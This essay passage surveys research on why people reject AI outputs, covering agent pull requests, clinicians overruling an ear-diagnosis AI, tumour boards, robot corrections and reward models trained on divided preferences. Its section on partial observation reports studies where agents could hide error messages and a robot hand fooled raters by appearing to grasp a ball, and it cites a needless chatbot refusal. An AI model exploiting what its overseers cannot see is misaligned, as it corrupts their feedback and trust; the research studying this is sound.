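Pull requests are often rejected without feedback, whether or not AI wrote the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* found no feedback on 69.0% of rejected agent pull requests and on 62.4% of a comparison group of 109 rejected pull requests without an agent label.

### When the rejected output was right

Unlike most closed pull requests, some medical images come with a correct answer against which to check the human's verdict. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three otology professors and ten residents to diagnose 100 ear images as showing one of two middle-ear diseases or neither. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same images with an AI system's diagnosis in view, but no confidence level or explanation from the system.

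In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians then accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. The clinician's final diagnosis was right in 33 of those 104.

The other 71 were wrong, but that doesn't make the AI right in all of them, since there were three possible answers. Yi and colleagues don't report how often it was, but their totals narrow it down:

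1. The AI misdiagnosed 5 of the 100 images, so its advice was wrong in 65 of the 1,300 readings.
2. Clinicians accepted wrong advice in 16 of the disagreements and correctly rejected it in 33. This leaves 16 readings with wrong advice.
3. The counts of how diagnoses changed between the two sessions imply that in 9 to 14 of these, the clinician's first diagnosis was the same wrong answer as the AI's, so they were not among the disagreements.
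4. The clinician and the AI were therefore both wrong in only 2 to 7 of the 71 cases, and the AI was right in 64 to 69.

So between 62% and 66% of the 104 diagnoses that clinicians rejected were correct. A rejection was still evidence of error, because the AI was wrong in at least 34% of the rejected cases, compared with 5% of cases overall. But errors were so rare overall that the AI was usually right even when clinicians rejected its diagnosis. A learner that treated all 104 rejections as corrections would mostly unlearn correct answers.

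The junior residents were right in only 8 of their 48 rejections, compared with 11 of 26 for the professors and 14 of 30 for the senior residents. A learner could reasonably give more weight to a professor's rejection than to a junior resident's, though even the professors were wrong in most of their rejections.

The 104 cases exclude 33 other rejections of correct advice, in which the clinician first gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI but then chose a wrong one with the AI's answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues think this reflects ordinary variation in a person's judgment between sessions.

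Most of these look like mistaken rejections, since a doctor who learned the true diagnosis would presumably withdraw the objection. But the diagnosis treated as true was the shared opinion of two otologists, with no further test to confirm it. The researchers also removed every image on which the two disagreed, which may have made both the AI and the clinicians look more accurate than they would be on difficult cases. The AI's accuracy was 95%, against 54% to 79% for the groups of clinicians working alone. The result shows that mistaken rejections can outnumber justified ones when a system is much more accurate than the people judging it, but it does not give a rate for ordinary practice, let alone for the alerts that doctors override in busy hospitals.

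### Evidence that does not depend on the verdict

For code, the most direct independent evidence is a test that passed before the agent's change and fails after it. Checking the earlier result matters because the project may already have had failing tests. Rabbi and colleagues made the same comparison for security weaknesses by running an automatic scanner on each project before and after the change. The scanner reported new weaknesses in 104 of 675 security-related pull requests. Scanners raise false alarms, but maintainers merged many of the changes with reported weaknesses, so acceptance doesn't establish that code is sound either.

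A correct output can also fail because the test is flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, since developers wrote them to check one particular change, and an agent that solves the problem differently might fail. This seems to be uncommon in at least one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from open-source projects. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of them.

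Passing the tests is weaker evidence, because tests cover only some of the ways code can go wrong. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) uses agents' patches (sets of code changes) for Django, a tool for building websites. The researchers selected 60 patches that passed the benchmark's own tests but failed a stronger set, and 30 that passed both. Three of those 30 were also wrong. Each failed on an input that the official fix handled but no test used.

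A second reviewer can find problems that tests miss, but reviewers often disagree. METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that other maintainers had already merged, without telling them which were which. They accepted only about 68% of the human-written patches. Some of the disagreement may come from the setting, since the code was old and the reviewers couldn't run the usual automatic checks. Still, if maintainers reject about a third of the work their projects have already accepted, one person's rejection is weak evidence of an error.

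The reviewer's stated reason can be much stronger evidence when it can be tested. If a reviewer says that the code fails on 29 February, anyone can run it and check. A complaint that the code is clumsy can't be tested this way. A second opinion can show whether other maintainers agree, but they may simply share the reviewer's taste.

Later events sometimes help show whether the output was at fault. If the maintainer merges the same library swap after the release, the original proposal was probably sound. Raskin and colleagues found 12 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-value AI work and replaced with another one containing some or all of the same changes. A later fix for the same bug can also serve as a reference, because both versions can be run on the same inputs and their results compared. But usually nobody runs rejected code again, so there is no later outcome to check.

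Some rejections come with no independent evidence that the output was at fault. In 92 of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, the maintainer saw no value in the change. Tests can show that such a change works, but not that it was worth making. Unless the change violates a written project standard, it seems better not to record these cases as model errors.

### Excusing real errors

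A developer who learns that many rejections have causes other than model error may start to explain away real errors. Most of these studies assigned each pull request one main reason, so a label such as "duplicate" or "inactive" doesn't mean the code was good. Reviewers may have ignored some of the abandoned pull requests because the code looked bad at a glance. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* finds that each additional failed check is associated with about 15% lower odds of merging, but it doesn't report how many of the abandoned pull requests had failed checks.

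The 26 pull requests that Abujadallah and colleagues attribute to the agent's provider are another example. In 23 of them the agent broke down, became unreachable or produced faulty output, and in the other three it hit a usage limit. The maintainer didn't cause these problems, and a competent worker would usually have delivered something. But if a session crashed, the fix belongs in the software that runs the agent, and retraining the model on the rejection would not help.

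Relying on tests can also excuse errors. In METR's study, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they turned down human-written ones. They objected to some for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code. A developer who trusted the tests would have put all of these rejections down to fussy reviewers. (METR studied models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and gave them only one attempt, so the proportion may be different for current agents.)

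To avoid this, a developer can record whether the output was faulty separately from why the person rejected it, and run the same checks on every rejected output, including the duplicates and the inactive ones. If a duplicate also contains a bug, the developer can record both facts. The bug is a reason to improve the agent's code even if the maintainer never noticed it.

### What to do with unexplained rejections

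Peralta and colleagues recommend treating the unknown third separately or leaving it out when evaluating agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* proposes two simple rules for finding these cases in a large dataset without reading every discussion. One removes pull requests that their own author closed within seven days, and the other removes those closed within 45 days by someone who left no comment. The rules have average precision of 69% and 73%, so they also discard some rejections that had a stated reason.

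Leaving out the unexplained cases can also distort the result, since people don't choose at random which rejections to explain. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a study by Hindi and colleagues in which most rejected pull requests had no comments on the code. Among those with review comments, the study found that functional failures were the main problem. Reviewers may be more likely to comment when they find a specific bug than when they have lost interest. If so, model errors are overrepresented among the explained cases. The bias could also run the other way if maintainers don't bother to comment on hopeless code.

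Criticism in the comments doesn't reliably show why an output was rejected either. According to *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), features and functional correctness were the most common subject of review comments on both 483 rejected pull requests and 2,035 accepted ones. Security problems came up more often in the rejected group (5.6% against 3.1%), but were rare in both.

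Whether maintainers give a reason for rejecting a pull request may depend more on the project than on the code. Raskin and colleagues, whose data run to July 2026, found no stated reason for 439 of the pull requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop, and 339 of these came from two projects. They suspect that the maintainers were tired of responding, though a policy of not replying is also possible. For another 117, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, which doesn't identify a fault in it.

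A developer can still resolve some of these cases by running the tests on the closed code, checking whether another change replaced it, and asking a second reviewer who doesn't know about the first decision. If these checks find a bug, the developer can treat the case as a model error whatever the maintainer was thinking. If they find nothing, the developer can keep the rejection on file with its cause marked as unknown and leave the model's weights unchanged. Giving a range for how often an agent fails, such as the 36% to 69% in Peralta and colleagues' data, is more honest than counting every silent closure as an error or as noise.

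## Missing context: when the model or the person lacked a fact

When tests and second opinions reveal no fault in a rejected output, the rejection may be due to a missing fact. In the date-library example, the agent may not have known that the project supports an old runtime. Telling the agent can fix this if it can use the information. A robot that doesn't measure how far a cup is tilted can't use people's corrections to the tilt, however often they make them.

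Sometimes the person lacks the fact instead. The maintainer may see only the changed code, not the speed test the agent ran before proposing it. If she closes the pull request because she thinks the new library is slow, she has rejected a good change by mistake. The agent should then show her the test results, and its model may not need updating.

### Facts that nobody gave the model

Medical records rarely contain everything that doctors know about a patient. In many hospitals, a group of specialists called a tumour board agrees on each cancer patient's treatment. Suppose the guidelines recommend a drug that has already damaged a patient's nerves. A board that knows this will choose something else. An AI system working from a summary that leaves out the nerve damage would recommend the drug, and so would a competent doctor who had read only that summary.

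The same applies if the patient has told her doctor that she doesn't want chemotherapy. Her wish is a preference, but it counts as missing context here because the system would have given different advice if her wish had been in its input.

*AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews 29 publications on AI and tumour boards. It reports that boards in several studies overruled AI advice that followed the guidelines, for good reasons missing from the AI's input, such as other illnesses, earlier side effects or the patient's preferences.

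Missing context probably does lead people to reject AI outputs, but one of the two studies cited for this gives only weak support. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.0 with a tumour board in Athens on 599 cases. The board made its decisions without the AI's advice, so it wasn't rejecting an AI output. The researchers gave ChatGPT summaries that included other illnesses and earlier treatments, but not patients' wishes or the limits of the hospital's resources. They also didn't record why the board and the model differed in each case.

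Patients' wishes can't explain all the differences, because they don't affect a cancer's stage, which describes how far it has developed. ChatGPT and the board disagreed about the stage in 22.9% of cases, compared with 10.5% for surgery, 8.2% for chemotherapy and 6.8% for targeted drugs. They disagreed about it most often for endometrial cancer, whose staging rules are complex and have changed recently. ChatGPT had instructions to follow the latest guidelines, so where the board was right, many of these disagreements were probably model errors.

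Missing facts are a more plausible explanation when a cancer has come back. The odds of a disagreement about treatment were 2.8 times as high for these patients. Pergialiotis and colleagues suggest that earlier treatments, lasting side effects and changes in anatomy influence the board in ways that are hard to put in a written summary. But guidelines are also less definite about recurrent cancer, so the model may do worse on these cases even with all the facts.

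Some relevant facts may not be written down. *The role of artificial intelligence in postoperative clinical decision-making for pancreatic cancer* (2026) suggests that experienced pathologists notice patterns under the microscope that they don't mention in standard reports. A board can hear about these patterns in the meeting and choose a stronger or milder treatment because of them.

Comparing recommendations with the guidelines can help show where facts may have been missing. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the German guidelines and summaries of 30 patients who had had surgery. The model's advice and the tumour board's each fully matched the guidelines in 21 cases. Both matched in 17 cases, only the model's in four, only the board's in four, and neither in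 five.

The four cases where only the model followed the guidelines are the best candidates for missing context, because the board may have known a reason to depart from them, though it may also have made a mistake. In the four cases where only the board followed the guidelines, an error is more likely, because the model had them and still did not follow them.

A more direct test is to give the model the missing fact and see whether its advice changes. Pergialiotis and colleagues recommend similar experiments. One run isn't enough, though, because models can give different advice on the same input. Krollmann and colleagues ran every case three times under each of three sets of guidelines, and all three runs agreed in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guidelines. A developer would therefore need several runs with the fact and several without it.

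If the test shows that a fact was missing, the remedy is to supply it, for example by adding a field for past side effects to the summary form. Follow-up questions from the model could also help, but Pergialiotis and colleagues' set-up didn't allow them. Training the model to stop recommending the drug would be a mistake, since most patients may tolerate it well.

### When the model cannot represent the fact

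A language model can read almost any fact that someone puts into words, but many robots choose their movements using only a fixed list of measurements, called features. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a person corrects such a robot by pushing its arm.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and the only feature it uses is the cup's distance from the table. Someone sees that the cup is tilted, twists the arm to straighten it, and accidentally presses the arm down a little. An ordinary learning method assumes that every push concerns a feature the robot already uses, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

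Bobu and colleagues' method makes the robot check how well its features explain the push before learning from it:

1. The robot works out the path that the push would lead to, and how much this would change each feature it knows.
2. It calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same changes.
3. It compares the two. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else.
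4. It converts this comparison into a probability that the push was about a known feature. The lower the probability, the less it learns.

The comparison uses β, the number that describes how reliably a person picks what they prefer. The method estimates it as

estimated β = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

Here k is the number of separate forces that make up a push, and effort is the sum of their squares. An efficient push gives a high β and a wasteful one gives a low β. A low β can mean that the person is careless, or that their push only appears careless because the robot doesn't measure tilt.

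The following table shows two pushes with invented numbers. Each push has a twisting force and a downward force, so k is 2. Only the downward force changes the cup's height.

| | Push to straighten the cup | Push to lower the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Twisting force | 3 | 0.5 |
| Downward force | 1 | 3 |
| Effort of the actual push | 10 | 9.25 |
| Effort of the gentlest push with the same effect on height | 1 | 9 |
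| Estimated β | 0.11 | 4 |

The robot still needs to know which values of β are low. The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and looked at how often each value of β occurred. Suppose values near 0.11 turn out to be nine times as common when the push concerns something the robot doesn't model. If both kinds of push were equally likely to begin with, there is a 10% chance that this one was about height. The robot then changes the weight it gives to height by roughly a tenth of what an ordinary learner would. (The real rule is more complicated, but it also gives a full update when the push is certainly about a known feature, and none when it certainly isn't.)

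### Tests with people and a real robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether β separates the two kinds of push. They asked 12 people to push a robot arm to change a cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. The robot only recorded the pushes. The researchers then calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included some of these features and not others. β was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017, the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). Pushes meant to correct a feature missing from the model also noticeably changed the features it included, so an ordinary learner would have learned the wrong things from them.

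In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. The robot carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks. Every participant did all four tasks with both the ordinary method and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

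The researchers measured how far the robot's movement was from the intended one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movement was significantly closer with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the difference was not significant (p = 0.9991), so caution didn't seem to make the robot worse at learning from corrections it could interpret. Participants also reported less evidence of unintended learning with the new method, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the task didn't differ significantly between methods.

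This is good evidence that the method prevents some wrong lessons, at least in simple tasks. The study had only 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the movement to aim for. People who are still deciding what they want may push less efficiently, and the robot could then ignore corrections that it should learn from.

### Noticing a gap does not fill it

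A low β means that the robot's features don't explain the push, but it doesn't show that the person cares about tilt, so the robot will carry the next cup at the same angle. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but that this is hard from one correction because so many features could be missing. The person may also have pushed the arm by accident, in which case there is no feature to add.

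*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole movement. In the paper's examples, the robot's three features are how efficiently it moves, how close the cup is to the table, and how far the cup is from a laptop. From a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot infers the right weights with a high β. A real person's less steady demonstration gives the same weights with a lower β. When the demonstration is of keeping the cup away from a person's body, which isn't one of the three features, the robot assigns similar probabilities to all the possible weights and a very low β to each.

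The 2020 paper suggests several responses to a low β. A robot working with someone could stop and ask what they meant. One doing its own task nearby could ignore the correction and continue. It could also keep acting on its earlier beliefs, or give more weight to the parts of the task it is most sure about. Of these responses, only asking could reveal the missing feature.

The paper also describes a limit that gets more serious as models become more flexible. A robot with many features can usually find some combination that explains a push fairly well, even if the person pushed for a different reason. It may then attribute the remaining mismatch to a shaky hand. It would take many varied corrections to show that no single combination explains them all.

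This limit probably matters a great deal for reward models built from large language models, which can pick up on very many features. If a maintainer closes several pull requests because of the undocumented runtime, a reward model could fit those closures well using the pull requests' length, wording or number of changed files, and give no sign that anything was missing. The robot's short list of features makes it less capable but makes gaps easier to notice.

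### Asking which change should not matter

A robot can also fail because something in its surroundings has changed since training. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical household robot that has practised with ceramic and metal mugs. When its owner asks for her mug, which is glass, the robot crashes into the coffee table.

A competent worker could have picked up a glass mug, so the crash is a model error. But how the factory should retrain the robot depends on a fact it doesn't have. The owner may want the robot to treat all mugs alike, or she may think of the glass object as a cup and not want the robot to bring it when she asks for a mug. She is also unlikely to know that the glass caused the crash, because the mug's position and the table are equally plausible causes.

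Peng and colleagues' method finds the likely cause first and then asks the owner whether it should matter:

1. The owner demonstrates the task once.
2. The system edits the original scene, for example by changing the mug's material or colour. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot's own actions match the demonstration.
3. The owner sees the failure next to this counterfactual version, in which the robot succeeds with a ceramic mug. She says whether the material should affect what the robot does.
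4. If she says no, the system makes copies of her demonstration with every material it can generate and trains the robot on them. If she says yes, it doesn't make the copies.

The researchers tested the idea with 20 people and three simulated environments. In one, an agent moved to a coloured goal. In another, it had to collect a key and open a door on the way. In the third, a robot arm placed objects on a table, with 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. Each person judged 12 failures, giving 240 responses. Some failures happened because an object had changed, some because a new object had appeared, and some for a reason that wasn't on the list of possible edits, such as a goal in a different place.

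Participants first watched the failure, named its cause and said whether that cause should matter for the task. They then saw the counterfactual version and answered again. In all three environments, they identified the cause significantly more accurately after seeing the counterfactual (p < 0.001), and they improved most in the one with the most shapes and colours. In an earlier pilot, five people tried to identify the relevant features in that environment without a counterfactual, and none did better than chance.

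The participants didn't simply agree with whatever the system suggested. When the changed feature mattered to the task, as when the instruction was to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed a red one, they correctly said 79% of the time that the counterfactual didn't fit. In the other 21%, a system that trusted their answers could have taught the agent to ignore a colour it was supposed to notice.

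The accuracy results may overstate the benefit, because people saw each failure a second time before giving their second answer. A program supplied the demonstrations, so the study didn't test whether owners can provide good ones. The researchers also told participants what the task required, whereas a real owner would have to go by her own wishes.

The method has a limit similar to the robot arm's, in that it can vary only the features on its list. It also needs software that can edit those features realistically. The experiment tried every possible edit, which may be too slow in a cluttered room. Owners also can't give mixed answers, such as accepting blue and green mugs but not red ones. But when the relevant feature is on the list, a person only has to answer one specific question, which is much easier than explaining a failure from scratch.

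### When the person has a false belief

In the examples so far, the person understood the situation well enough to correct the system. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies how to infer what people want when they may be wrong about the facts. In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter route that passes a doughnut shop. The walker may be avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop in the area was closed.

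Their method uses Bayesian inference to estimate the walker's preferences and beliefs together. If the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route suggests a strong liking for noodles, but if they knew it was closed, the route doesn't show whether they like noodles.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain such routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously gone to the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This experiment didn't test false beliefs, but Evans and colleagues report that across their experiments people explained choices by systematic causes, including false beliefs, more than by random error.

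The same reasoning applies to the maintainer who closes the pull request that swaps the library. Using invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that she cares about speed and, independently, a 30% chance that she wrongly believes the new library is slow. If she cares about speed and knows that the library is fast, she closes the pull request with probability 0.1. Otherwise she has no reason to want the change, and closes it with probability 0.8.

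| What she wants and believes | Before | Chance of closing | After she closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about speed, knows it is fast | 35% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Cares about speed, thinks it is slow | 15% | 0.8 | 22% |
| Doesn't care about speed, knows it is fast | 35% | 0.8 | 50% |
| Doesn't care about speed, thinks it is slow | 15% | 0.8 | 22% |

After the rejection, the chance that she cares about speed falls from 50% to 28%. If the agent then learns that she knew the library was fast, the chance falls to 11%. But if the agent learns that she thought the library was slow, the chance returns to 50%, because she would have closed the pull request whether or not she cared about speed. An agent that ignores her beliefs would stop suggesting faster code to her, even though she may well want it.

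### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

AI agents often do much of their work out of sight, so users form beliefs about it from a log or a short summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a learner can infer from such users. They keep the standard choice formula but replace the reward for what actually happened with the reward that the person expects, given what they saw:

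expected reward = sum of (probability the person gives to each possible event × reward of that event)

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a software package called NumPy. By default the log shows only errors, so it doesn't mention NumPy whether the installation succeeds or the agent skips it. The agent can instead produce a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but is a nuisance to read.

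Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, a skipped one is worth 0, and reading the detailed log subtracts 1. The user thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success. The expected reward is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the silent log and 10 − 1 = 9 for the detailed log, so the user will usually reject the silent installation, although it is the better result.

A learner that assumes the user knew what happened will conclude that the silent installation is worth 8 less than the detailed one. If the learner knows about the user's suspicion, and knows from other feedback that a skipped installation is worth 0, it can correct for the suspicion by solving 0.1 × (value of success) = 1, which gives the right answer, 10.

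This correction isn't always possible, even with unlimited feedback. Suppose a user sees the same log after two different events and thinks each is equally likely. Raising the value of one event by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the user's expected reward the same, so all their choices stay the same too. Lang and colleagues call the value changes that feedback can't reveal in this way the ambiguity. They prove that feedback determines the values, apart from a constant added to all of them, exactly when there is no ambiguity.

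The researchers tested the idea in four settings, using simulated users whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Two settings were based on the NumPy example and two on an example in which the agent could hide error messages. The ordinary learner never found the best action. In one setting, where the simulated user gave a silent success a 10% chance, as above, it chose the detailed log. The learner that took beliefs into account found the best action in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the feedback was ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the other three, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

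These results show that knowing what the person believed can help, but a real system would have to estimate those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the estimated beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. They also note that people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events on a computer.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of features, such as how close to finished a person thinks a task is. It discusses an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it appeared to grasp a ball. In some videos the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounts for the person's belief that they saw a grasp can reward grasping instead of what the hand actually did.

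Rejections work the same way. If a person rejects a successful grasp because they think the hand missed the ball, the learner should conclude that they dislike misses. If the maintainer rejects the new library because she thinks it is slow, the learner should conclude that she doesn't want a slower library. That conclusion is probably true, and it gives the agent no reason to avoid fast libraries.

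The theory also covers people who see everything but don't understand all of it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof and still can't tell whether it is correct. Ambiguity can remain here too. If the maintainer always believes that extra dependencies make a program slower, we can't tell from her rejections whether she dislikes the dependencies or the slowness. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about what she sees are varied enough to cover all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

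Nobody has a complete list of the features a person thinks in. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of the person's beliefs can be enough if its features can be translated into the person's own in a way that fits those beliefs. They propose building such models from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The internal representations of foundation models may already contain many human concepts. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

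Showing people more of what happened would avoid some of this guesswork, but it takes up their time. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. An agent that attaches every log to every pull request would waste the maintainer's time in the same way. A less time-consuming first step is to record what the person could see when they rejected an output. If the speed test wasn't on the maintainer's screen, the agent can send her the result and ask her to look again before anyone changes the model.

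## Differing values: when informed people disagree about the output

Suppose the agent sends the maintainer its speed test, and she reads it and still closes the pull request. She now knows that the new library is fast, so she may simply care more about keeping dependencies few. But one more rejection doesn't establish that. Each possible explanation predicts something different about what would happen next:

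- If the rejection was noise, such as a slip or a passing mood, she may decide differently when she sees the same change again.
- If she made an error or still lacked a fact, she will change her mind when someone corrects her.
- If the request was ambiguous, her disagreement with a colleague who would merge the change will disappear once they agree on what the request meant.
- If their values differ, both will repeat their decisions, and neither an explanation nor a clearer request will bring them together.

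How much disagreement to expect depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a scale of subjectivity. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake to fix. Whether someone finds language sexist depends on their own beliefs and experiences, so disagreement about it is worth keeping as information, though some of it will still be noise.

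Stricter instructions can hide differing values. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that classified violence on television. The researchers focused on getting high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgment few viewers would share.

### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, four people per pair chose the better answer or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a gap of two points or more between two answers as a strong preference.

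A pair of answers counted as diverging if people preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had someone who strongly preferred it.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the reasons into ten categories. A pair can diverge for several reasons, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%. The last column applies the test of whether equally informed people could still disagree.

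| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Differing values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Usually not |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Yes, as a matter of taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Yes, as a matter of taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Yes |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Partly |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Often |
| What the model can do | 4% | 4% | Usually not |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% | Often |
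| How to refuse | 20% | 0% | Often |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Sometimes |

In one unclear request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer described what such a server is like, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Two judges who want the same things from a chatbot could still disagree about which of these the user meant, and one more sentence from the user would settle the disagreement.

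The next four rows of the table concern style. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer took 356 words and the other 53. Someone who likes detail and someone who likes brevity can both understand the answers and still choose differently. Technical level is less clearly a matter of taste, because the best explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends partly on how much physics the user knows, which is a question of fact.

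Some of the clearest conflicts of values are over refusals. When a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one model refused and the other engaged with the request. But some refusals are model errors. In another case, a model said it could not evaluate "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". A competent worker would read this as 27 − 7 and answer 20, so the refusal was an error even if some judges accepted it.

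The last category covers errors in the answers, which judges may miss or consider more or less serious. For example, someone asked how to find a generator of a mathematical group, and one answer mistakenly recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A judge who preferred that answer because she missed the error would presumably change her mind on learning of it, but one who noticed it and still preferred the answer for its clarity has different priorities.

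Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes by the judges. Their categories support this if "preferences" includes different readings of an unclear request, but differing values account for a smaller share. They inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text, and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Asking the judges might not have revealed the real reasons, since people sometimes invent reasons afterwards. Nobody checked whether the judges would make the same choice again.

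Standard reward models largely fail to detect these disagreements. One model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when people agreed which was better, and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When people strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie. When the researchers tried using a small gap to identify the divided pairs, the standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice didn't help.

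Language models that act as judges have the same problem, and they can penalize a model for asking what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 requests in the WildBench benchmark most likely to divide people. A model asked for clarification in six of the unclear ones, and the judge marked it as the loser in five of those.

### What a reward model learns from a mixed population

There is a mathematical reason why a single score can't represent a divided population well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. The judge's identity, her mood and the instructions she followed are usually hidden.

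With hidden context, standard training provably ranks outputs by a voting rule called Borda count, assuming unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another output.

Suppose a coding agent works on many projects and can offer either change A, which adds no dependencies, or change B, which uses a faster date library. For 70% of the projects, A is worth 1 and B is worth nothing. The other 30% process dates constantly, so B is worth 10 to them and A is worth nothing.

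| | Comparisons won | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |
| B | 30% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |

The reward model will rank A above B, although B's average benefit is more than four times as high. Under the standard choice formula, it will score A higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same whether B was worth 0.1 or 1,000 to the minority, because a comparison records only which option someone preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

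In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students may lose information they need to afford college.

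This doesn't mean developers should always maximise average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. It's also hard to check whether one person's 10 means the same as another's. But a developer who uses standard training has also chosen a way to settle conflicts between people, perhaps without realising it.

Borda count can also pick a different winner from simple majority rule. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to a third option C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats both rivals but averages 51%, whereas B averages 69.5% (the mean of 49% and 90%). The reward model therefore ranks B first, though it would rank A first if the dataset didn't contain C.

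Hidden context is less harmful when it adds the same kind of random variation to every output, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. The conflict between the two groups of projects doesn't meet this condition.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output. One version predicts the centre and width of a bell curve, and another gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training adjusts these ranges until they reproduce how often people chose each output. The researchers measure the effect of hidden context with

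r² = variation between outputs' average scores ÷ (that variation + average variation within each output's range)

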